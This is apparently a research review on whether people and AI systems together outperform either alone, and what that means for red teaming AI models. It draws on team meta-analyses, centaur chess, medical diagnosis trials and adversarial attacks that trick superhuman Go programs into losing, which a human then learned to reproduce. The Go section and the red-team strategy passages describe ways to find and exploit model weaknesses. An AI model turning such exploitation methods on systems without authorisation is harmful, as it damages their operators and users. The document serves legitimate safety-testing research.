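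Both shares are out of all cases. If a model judges 90 of 100 chat transcripts correctly and a person overturns 12 of its verdicts, 5 rightly and 7 wrongly, the number of correct verdicts drops to 88. Campagner and colleagues call it a "dominance trap" when an AI is so strong that people can't pick out its errors. They saw this in four of seven clinical datasets.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to who can choose well between a human's answer and an AI's. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) found that a less accurate partner sometimes made the better team, because its confidence was a more reliable sign of whether it was right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that a person who weighed advice perfectly could never do worse by receiving it, though the benefit would shrink the more the two partners'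 information overlapped. Such a person could also copy the AI, so a team that scores below its AI is losing accuracy through its choices about whose answer to use.

Better choices may still not be enough with current models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compares human and model predictions on several forecasting benchmarks and finds that their errors do not differ enough in the way complementarity requires. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

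### Generative AI and the critics of the average

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were classifiers and other older kinds of AI. The losses seemed to be fading over time, with a synergy score of −0.56 for experiments published in 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect.

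Generative AI has not continued that improvement. In *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation of 0.53 and synergy of −0.35. The synergy figure comes from 54 experiments, and leaving out eight with unusual results weakens it to −0.20, still clearly below zero. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. Humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI system checked another 30 and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The analysis also excludes work that hasn't yet been peer-reviewed, so it lags behind the strongest models.

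*AutoAnalysis* provides better evidence than its predecessor for dividing work between people and AI. Experiments in which people and AI handled different subtasks showed more synergy than the others (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as something to test in new experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

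For creation tasks, most of the newer evidence is about whether people do better with AI than without it. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 21 comparisons with 2,798 participants and found that people using generative AI produced more creative ideas than people without it, with an effect size of g = 0.27 (0.02 to 0.53). This result doesn't show whether the AI would have done better alone.

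Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice, and did not tell participants whether their answers were correct. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback. Synergy was −0.31 when people saw explanations from the AI but got no feedback, and 0.30 when they got both. The second estimate rests on 24 comparisons, and its range (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No study varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those ten could explain the difference. Even so, the objection weakens any claim that adding people to a stronger AI must worsen its results.

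### Which results carry over to red teaming

Red teaming combines a creation task, writing an open-ended attack message, with a decision task, judging whether the reply is a failure. The search for failures as a whole differs from both, because one success is enough and failed attempts do no damage.

| Part of the work | Kind of task | How a person could lower the result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks | Creation | By using money that would have paid for more automated attacks |
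| Approving attacks before they go out | Decision | By blocking attacks that would have worked |
| Judging replies | Decision | By replacing correct verdicts with wrong ones |
| Adding up successes | Any success counts | By merging different failures as duplicates |

The losses in the meta-analyses carry over most directly to judging. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested judging on 3,957 questions like those that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model's answer is deceptive. The majority view of three human raters was right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. An ideal referee who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. Assuming independent errors would have put that ceiling at 87%, so the ideal scores for hotel reviews and birds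 are probably too high as well. The errors of people and models still overlapped less than those of two different models.

Shi and colleagues could not find a way to achieve this gain. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–model pairings. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the mixed answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the human or the model alone, whichever was better.

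AI help made the raters' errors more like a model's. In one method, a model offered up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, it split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Overall human accuracy barely changed, reaching 61.7% and 64.5% respectively. But on questions that the comparison model got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 37% to 21% with the first method and from 36% to 22% with the second. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to prove cause and effect. They also chose tasks on which models scored below 70%, so the near-tie between people and AI would not hold for easier judgements. For a red team, the risk is that a tester who sees the model's verdict first will miss the same failures as the model.

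In a search, a failure counts whichever partner finds it, so the −0.54 for tasks where AI is stronger does not predict a similar loss when people and models search separately. The condition from Donahue and colleagues still applies in a different form, because people add nothing to the total if the automated attacker finds every failure that they find. Knowing whom to trust matters less, because the team can send both attacks and look at the replies, but it matters again when the replies are hard to judge. For example, it takes an expert to recognise a subtly wrong dosage, whereas anyone can compare a waterproof rating with a product listing.

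When a tester approves attacks one by one, the search becomes a series of decisions again. Suppose an automated attacker proposes 100 attacks, of which 20 would work, and a tester approves 50. If 30% of the approved attacks work, the tester has done better than chance, but the team gets 15 successes instead of the 20 it would have got by trying all 100. Approval helps only when each attempt takes a lot of time or computing, for instance when an agent must run for an hour. If the team can make only 50 attempts, the tester's 15 successes are better than the 10 expected from random picks.

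The positive figure for creation tasks supports mixed teams less than it appears to, because people were usually better at those tasks than the AI of 2020 to 2023. OpenAI's attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, so a red team using it would be a case where the AI is stronger. If people rewrote each of its attacks, the setup would resemble the experiment with edited summaries, except that the editors would be weaker than the AI whose work they edited.

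The experiments mostly scored the average quality of what people produced, while a red team benefits from its best attempts. Suppose one team writes ten attacks that each have a 10% chance of working, and another writes nine with no chance and one with a 90% chance. The first team's attacks are slightly better on average, but it has only a 65% chance of finding the failure, against 90% for the second. A partner who contributes a few unusual ideas can therefore be valuable to a red team even if most of those ideas are poor.

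Feedback is another reason to expect red teams to do better than the teams in a typical experiment. A tester sees the target's reply after every attack, so they can learn which of the AI teammate's suggestions are worth following. If the tester can tell a real failure from a harmless reply, these conditions are closer to those in which Berger and colleagues found signs of synergy.

Average accuracy can also hide the failures that matter most. A reviewer of an early draft of the 2024 meta-analysis made this objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, arguing that organisations keep people in high-stakes work because they fear rare errors, which barely affect an average. The published version says people may be worth including for this reason even when the AI is more accurate overall. This reason holds only if people catch such errors, and how they work with AI may affect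 whether they do. When Shi and colleagues showed raters detailed plans for unsafe actions by an AI agent, the raters recognised 89.7% of them as unsafe without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of AI assistance.

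## What chess and Go show when the machine becomes the stronger player

Teams of a human and a chess program, known as centaurs, did well against programs playing alone in the mid-2000s. Their advantage had become small by 2014, though people often cite chess as proof that a human and a machine together beat either alone. An example from Go is closer to red teaming. A program trained to attack a superhuman Go program found a weakness in it, and a person then learned to exploit that weakness without a computer's help.

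### Advanced Chess and the 2005 tournament

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he arranged a match in León, Spain, in which he and Veselin Topalov each used a PC running chess software during the games, a format he called Advanced Chess. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that they drew 3–3, a month after he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. He thinks the software caught both players' tactical mistakes, which removed his advantage in calculation. Since both men had a computer, the match could not show whether a human with a computer beats a computer alone.

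Freestyle tournaments came closer to a test of mixed teams because anyone could enter, including chess programs (engines) playing alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes them from Advanced Chess, in which a single player uses engines to extend their own analysis. A freestyle team could combine several people and several engines.

The server Playchess hosted eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they used three ordinary computers and beat teams with grandmasters rated about 1,000 points above them. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, also finished behind them. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer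 alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

Calling the winners "weak" is misleading, though. *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (ChessBase, 2005), their own account, describes two people with a lot of practice at this kind of chess. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, divided the analysis between them and compared different engines' evaluations of the promising lines. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate particular kinds of position. Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of games on Playchess, and their preparation lasted until the 18th move. Five moves later they rejected almost every engine's top move and played one that forced their opponent to reposition his queen.

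They won the final 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws. In an earlier match, they had reached a position they thought was probably lost. The tournament is good evidence that skilled amateurs could compete with grandmasters who also had computers, but weak evidence that process generally matters more than strength, because nobody compared similar teams using different processes.

### How the human advantage shrank

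The centaurs of 2005 to 2008 had some advantage over engines. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to assess 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by computers alone in the same years. Freestyle teams had 85 of the top 100 performances, ranked by how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best. Their average error was slightly larger than the computers', but this was due to one series of engine matches with longer time limits than the freestyle tournaments.

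More time may also have helped people. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, won two games and drew one against the computer Hydra in a 2005 match that lasted many months. Correspondence players have days to consider each move, and international correspondence championships do not forbid engines, so players have time to check an engine's first suggestion.

By 2014 engines were much stronger. That year Nickel directed a tournament of 30 entrants who could choose in each round whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gives the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. The last column below counts a draw as half a win:

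| Centaurs against engines alone | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |
| Centaur had White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Centaur had Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Against the engine Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Against all other engines | 66 | 20 | 37 | 9 | 58% |

The centaurs had White more often, which is an advantage because White moves first. With colours evenly split, their score would have been about 54%. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall score runs from about 50% to 62%, so the centaurs' true advantage could have been close to zero. They had no lead against Cryptic, a private engine running on unusually powerful computers.

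A human-led team won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points from 29 games (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). The result is weak evidence of how centaurs (humans playing with engines) compare with engines alone, because only two of the 30 entrants relied entirely on engines. A large team did not seem essential. Ang's *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (2014) lists four people in the winning team, but Alcala came second working alone.

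One game from the tournament shows how a person can fail to add anything. Erdogan Günes had a winning move, but several engines rated it as a draw, so he trusted them and chose a simpler line. His opponent saw the danger because he was running a different engine, Komodo. Nickel later found that Stockfish needed three minutes to find the win, and that Houdini, another leading engine, was only beginning to favour the move after 80 minutes. Günes needed to notice that one engine's evaluation was unreliable and consult another, which would have helped him more than deeper knowledge of chess.

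Draws also left people less room to contribute. About 67% of all games in Nickel's tournament were drawn, as were 72.5% of the games between centaurs. If an engine's moves are already good enough to draw, a person can improve the result only by finding a way to win. In another freestyle tournament, in 2017, an engine finished first and the best centaur finished third.

Experts were already divided by then. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others thought that centaurs no longer had a major advantage and would probably soon lose what remained of it. Kasparov said in 2017 that a centaur with the right operator could still outperform the best computers. In 2018 the writer James Bridle gave a popular version of the story that went further, saying that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. The results from 2014 and 2017 do not support that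 claim.

### The skill of choosing between moves

Being good at chess does not seem to make someone good at centaur chess, in which players use engines. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players who had competed in both ordinary and centaur tournaments. In ordinary chess, a rating one standard deviation higher (about 183 points) raised a player's chance of winning a game by roughly 22 percentage points. In centaur games, the rating had almost no effect. Past results in centaur chess did predict success, with an increase of one standard deviation adding 7.6 percentage points to the chance of winning.

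Krakowski and colleagues also examined the backgrounds of 12 tournament winners. Ten had studied computing or data science, and the six who had an official chess rating averaged a modest 1,994. The strength of a player's engine did not predict results either, probably because everyone could get a very good one. The share of draws rose from 39% in ordinary chess to 54% in centaur chess and 77% in games between engines alone.

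These figures compare centaurs only with each other, so they show which people work well with an engine, not whether a centaur plays better than the engine alone. Past results are also a vague measure of skill, because they could reflect better preparation, better choice of engines or better judgement about when to overrule them. The study gives companies hiring red teamers a reason to test candidates on the combined task instead of assuming that the best manual attackers will work best with a model.

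Overruling an engine means choosing between two moves, and Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, isolated that choice by building a centaur entirely from programs. Maia, which had learned to imitate human players, stood in for the person. Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself, was the engine. When they disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between their suggestions. Each arrangement played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5:

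| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong chess engine as manager | up to 0.50 |
| A manager trained on the results of the team's games | 0.54 |
| An oracle that played out both options | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but it was only a moderately good manager, and making it stronger hardly helped. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if a player of its own strength would continue the game, although Maia and Leela would be playing the later moves. The trained manager was given only the position, not the two suggested moves, and learned which partner to rely on in each position.

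The oracle shows how much the other managers missed. It tried each suggestion against a copy of the opponent, played the game to the end and chose the move with the better outcome. A real player could not do this because it requires knowing how the opponent will reply.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. With the weakest of these, both the strong engine and the trained manager still produced a team that beat Leela playing alone, but neither did with the other two. The oracle still found gains, so Maia still had some useful moves to offer, but they were hard to recognise. People had the same problem when they worked with a stronger AI in the general experiments.

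### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture groups they completely surround. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking programs could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights.

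The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed. They trained a second attacker against this protected version, and it learned to draw KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it.

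KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The second attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo used no search. It won 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting much stronger than the best human players. It still won 36 of 50 games against the original KataGo at ten million visits. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it lost the ring. The attacker was a poor Go player in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

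Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attacker's method by studying its games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

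The automated attacker discovered both weaknesses. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting either one. Pelrine then turned a set of game records into a method that people could use against other programs. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, and it won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People used the same idea to beat both of those programs, as well as FineArt and Sai, without training another attacker. Their wins do not give a success rate to compare with the attacker's, and an attacker trained against those programs might have done much better.

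People also shaped the automated search before Pelrine learned from it. One researcher had devised a board position that gave KataGo trouble, which inspired the project. The team later closed off the passing trick, which pushed the search toward other weaknesses. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* uses the term "diachronic coupling" for arrangements in which human and machine abilities combine in successive phases instead of at the moment of decision. In its chess example, players use a machine to learn ideas that are absent from human games. Pelrine's use of the attacker's games also fits the term.

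The case is a demonstration and doesn't compare teams with equal resources. The second attacker used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training, and nobody gave a group of Go experts comparable resources to look for weaknesses. The automated search found two distinct failures. Pelrine did not add a third, but he showed that one of them was easier to exploit, and affected more programs, than the automated results alone suggested.

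KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding ring positions to its training games. This stopped the existing attacker, but new training produced others. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) continued the contest with later versions:

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original ring attacker | 32 | 0 of 50 |
| May 2023 | Retrained attacker | 4,096 | 47% of 400 |
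| December 2023 | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Another ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |

Retraining the original attacker against the May 2023 version took more computing for each gain in win rate than attacking the unprotected program had. The fixes made the program harder to attack but did not remove the underlying fault. If the developers had tested only against the old attacker, they would have considered the May 2023 version fixed.

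### Where the comparison with red teaming breaks down

A chess team must choose one move. Suppose an engine is right in 90 of 100 disagreements with its human partner, the person is right in the other ten, and neither can tell which ten those are. The team does best by always following the engine, so it never plays the person's ten better moves. A red team with enough attempts could try both suggestions in all 100 cases and keep every success. If it can reset the target and repeat a conversation, it can do much of what Shoresh and Loewenstein's oracle did. The decline of centaur chess is therefore weak evidence that people stop finding additional failures once automated attackers become stronger.

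The rules of chess and Go also define what counts as winning, whereas a chatbot's replies can be hard to judge. These games therefore cannot show whether people are better at noticing kinds of harm that nobody has listed.

In each test, the Go attackers could also play one fixed version of KataGo thousands of times and learn from every game. A company may change its model, instructions or safeguards every week, and an automated attacker trained on last month's version may need more training. A person who understands why an attack worked may be able to adapt it sooner, as people did with other Go programs. But the ring attack was easy to learn by watching games, whereas a tester may learn nothing useful from an attack made of nonsense text.

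## What medical diagnosis shows about advice and pooled opinions

Medical researchers have tested two ways of combining people and models. In the first, a doctor sees a model's advice and decides whether to follow it. In the second, a fixed rule combines diagnoses that doctors and models made separately. Doctors who receive advice usually do better than doctors without it, but worse than the model alone. In a large study of the second method, the combined diagnoses were better than those from doctors or models alone.

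### Doctors who see the model's advice

One early trial found almost no benefit from advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, or with the usual sources alone. Each had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. Graders who did not know which group had written an answer scored the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

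The scoring may have favored GPT-4, because listing every relevant finding earns points and takes a doctor far longer than GPT-4. The model's score also comes from only three runs through the same six cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the doctors without GPT-4 is 2 to 30 points.

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, used a simpler measure, which was whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of up to ten. They tested AMIE, a Google model with extra medical training, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of 20 doctors read each case, and each wrote a list unaided. One then revised their list using search engines and other standard resources, and the other used those resources and AMIE. The correct diagnosis was on 33.6% of the unaided lists,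 44.4% of those revised with search and standard resources, and 51.7% of those revised with AMIE as well. It was on 59.1% of AMIE's own lists, although AMIE received only text while the doctors also had images and tables.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model and found a wider gap. In the trial, 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, were given up to ten complex kidney cases. Doctors in one group wrote their diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 57.5% of their final answers, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The doctors without AI had no other reference sources, so the benefit from GPT-5 might have been smaller if they could have used a search engine.

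In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the cases and scoring from Goh and colleagues' trial but changed the tool. Their customised GPT-4 analysed each case and listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis before writing their own, and 82% if they wrote their own first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores.

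| Trial | Measure | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Reasoning score (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in top ten | 33.6% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | Reasoning score (mean) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

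Three of the four trials show augmentation and none shows synergy. *RareLens* (2026) reports the same pattern for rare diseases.

Gains on difficult written cases may not lead to better care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Failures were so rare that even a trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit.

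### Why assisted doctors score below the model

Doctors often reject good advice. In the kidney trial, doctors gave 178 wrong initial answers where GPT-5 was right, and they corrected 85 of them (48%). They changed only one of 69 initially right answers to a wrong one after seeing a mistaken suggestion. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that individual physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors after seeing AI advice.

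Radiologists have also given advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays with help from an AI model. The model was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the model's output less weight than its accuracy justified.

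People can also trust a model too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which mistaken AI suggestions sharply reduced readers' accuracy, and in which even physicians trained in AI literacy followed bad advice. The harm from trusting a model too much or too little depends on how often it is right. GPT-5 was strong on the kidney cases, so doctors lost far more by rejecting its good suggestions than by accepting its bad ones.

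In the AMIE study, doctors who used AMIE added the correct diagnosis to 73 lists that had lacked it and removed it from 11. They could list ten diagnoses but listed fewer than eight on average after using AMIE, so many had room for more of its suggestions. McDuff and colleagues think that the doctors' own first lists influenced which suggestions they accepted, and that they discarded some correct ones.

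The way doctors questioned the model may also have mattered. Goh and colleagues note that GPT-4's answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and their doctors had to write their own. Doctors using AMIE reported that their follow-up questions could steer it towards conclusions the evidence did not support. Everett and colleagues built a detailed prompt into the tool, so doctors only had to paste in the case. The gain was between 7 and 10 points, up from 2 in the earlier trial. The prompt may not explain the whole improvement, because the trials were a year apart with different doctors and the newer tool also added the comparison of views.

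A doctor's diagnoses can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but doctors who made their diagnoses first pasted them into the same message as the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% when it had not. A doctor may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

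### Separate opinions and a rule for combining them

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, avoided these problems by never showing doctors the models' answers. They used 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had already submitted for 2,133 written cases on an online practice platform. Each diagnosis was a single answer or a ranked list. They gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for five diagnoses ranked by likelihood. They then simulated groups by combining the answers of different doctors and models.

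Before combining the answers, the researchers had to identify which ones meant the same disease. They converted every diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that lists synonyms under one entry. Matching words was enough for 84% of the doctors' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, a program that compares the meanings of phrases chose the closest entry.

Each diagnosis then received a score from every group member who had listed it:

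score of a diagnosis = sum over members of (member's weight ÷ rank the member gave it)

Suppose two doctors with a weight of 1 and a model with a weight of 1.2 each rank a different disease first, but all three rank a blood clot in the lung second. The clot scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 and tops the group's list, ahead of the model's first choice at 1.2. A disease that several members rank second can therefore beat one that a single member ranks first.

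The researchers used a fifth of the cases to set the members' weights and tested the groups on the rest. When the measure was whether a member had the right answer, every member started with a weight of 1. For each correct answer, a member's weight rose by the share of the group that got the case wrong. In a group of three, the only member to get a case right gained two-thirds, while nobody gained if all three were right. The doctors shared a single weight because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

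One doctor combined with one model did better than either alone. Adding a doctor improved every model, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. The strongest model improved least. Adding either of the two best models to a group of doctors improved the group's results more than adding another doctor did. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally helped a little.

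Zöller and colleagues also report how often one side listed a correct diagnosis that the other had missed. Their figures make it possible to estimate how often at least one side had it, which is the measure closest to a red team's total of distinct failures:

| Correct diagnosis listed by | With the strongest model | With the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 66% | 46% |
| One doctor | 51% | 51% |
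| The model or the doctor | about 76% | about 66% |
| Either, if their misses were independent | 83% | 74% |
| A group of five doctors | 78% | 78% |
| The model or the group | about 85% | about 81% |

The strongest model therefore added about 25 points to one doctor's score, while one doctor added about 10 points to the model's. The gains would have been larger if their errors had been independent, but doctors and models tended to miss some of the same cases. The estimates also assume that every diagnosis on either list counts, whereas the simulated groups could give only five.

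Doctors and models also made different mistakes when both were wrong. A doctor and a model were much less likely than two models to put the same wrong diagnosis first. Wrong answers from a mixed group were therefore spread across many diseases, while points for the correct diagnosis added up.

Doctors may have less to add to newer models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares doctors with five AI systems on 150 primary-care cases. One system, Doctorina, ranked a wrong diagnosis first in 27 cases, but at least one of the other four was right in 19 of those. In seven of the eight cases that all five got wrong, every doctor in the study was wrong too. Adding the doctors to a team with all five systems could therefore have contributed at most one correct diagnosis that the systems had all missed. The doctors might still have helped the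 team choose when the systems disagreed, but the other four systems could cover most of Doctorina's mistakes much more cheaply.

### Sorting cases before people read them

A third arrangement uses a model to decide how much human attention each case receives. The MASAI trial tested this in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

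Sánchez brings together the results for 105,934 women. The AI-supported group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and its reading workload was 44% lower. Its mammograms were read about 1.1 times each on average instead of twice, so roughly one in nine went to two radiologists. The number of cancers detected per reading was about 2.3 times as high as under standard double reading.

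Detecting more cancers would be less reassuring if screening were missing others. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the other. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

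MASAI is the strongest evidence here that combining humans and AI can find more with less human work. It had no arm in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it shows augmentation but cannot show synergy. The AI both sorted the mammograms and showed the radiologists its marks, and the trial could not separate the two effects. Nobody yet knows whether the extra detections reduce deaths.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a panel for discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. The first two readers could not dismiss the AI's advice because they never saw it, but the arrangement saved them no initial reading time.

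Rajpurkar has proposed a more radical way to sort chest X-rays. AI would read the cases on which it was confident, and radiologists would read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. His team found that the AI's advice helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

### Using these results in a red team

A red team can get independent first opinions by having testers write down their attack ideas and verdicts before they see a model's. It should also keep the testers' notes out of the model's prompt, because telling the AI to think independently did not work in the study by Everett and colleagues.

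Working independently may not improve each tester's own results. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps than those who saw it second. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which people who considered AI output alongside their own assessment did better than people and AI working in sequence. Independent work helps the team by keeping the two sets of answers different, but this benefit is lost if one person then decides which answers to keep.

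People may also put less effort into a first opinion if they know that help is coming. In the kidney trial, which assigned doctors at random, those who were about to see GPT-5's suggestions got only 25.4% of cases right at first, compared with 37.2% for those who would get no help. Everett and colleagues also scored doctors alone on first answers that the doctors could later revise, but that score was almost the same as the control group's in the earlier trial. A red team could guard against this by paying testers for what they find before the automated attacker's results arrive. It may also need to protect testers' skills. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely.

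A red team doesn't need to rank its findings, since it can keep every valid one. Weights become useful when people and models give conflicting verdicts on the same reply. The rule that Zöller and colleagues used rewards a member for being right when others are wrong. It would also suit a red team that wants to know which searcher contributes findings nobody else has. But the team would have to write its own rules for matching reports, whereas the researchers could use a vocabulary with more than 83,000 disorders.

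A red team could sort by case, assigning people to the scenarios where an automated attacker finds little or a model judge has low confidence. Relying on the model's confidence alone is risky, because a model can be confident and wrong, as KataGo was against the ring attack. MASAI limited this risk by having at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those the AI rated low-risk. People cannot read millions of red-team transcripts, but they can read a random sample of those the model labels harmless.

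The largest difference between the diagnosis studies and red teaming is that the studies had a correct diagnosis on record for every case, so the researchers could tell that five AI systems had all missed the same eight diagnoses. A red team has no record of the faults that people and models both overlooked.

Screening has a similar problem, because no one knows on the day of the test which cancers were missed. MASAI dealt with this by waiting for those cancers to appear. A company could count the failures that users report after release, though many users will not notice a made-up product feature or bother to report it. Planted faults give an answer sooner, and they would let the team decide how much weight to give people and models.

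## Who finds more alone: people or automated attackers

Up to 2025, researchers generally believed that skilled people were better than automated attackers at attacking AI systems. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues took this view in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They reported a competition in which people collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that its trained attacker, GPT-Red, had a large lead over people.

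The general experiments on human–AI teams suggest that a team is more likely to outperform both its members when the person is the stronger one. A red team therefore needs to know whether people or automated attackers are stronger on its own task. OpenAI's result is good evidence that an automated attacker can now do very well on a fixed list of scenarios, but how far it leads people is uncertain.

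### How GPT-Red learned to attack

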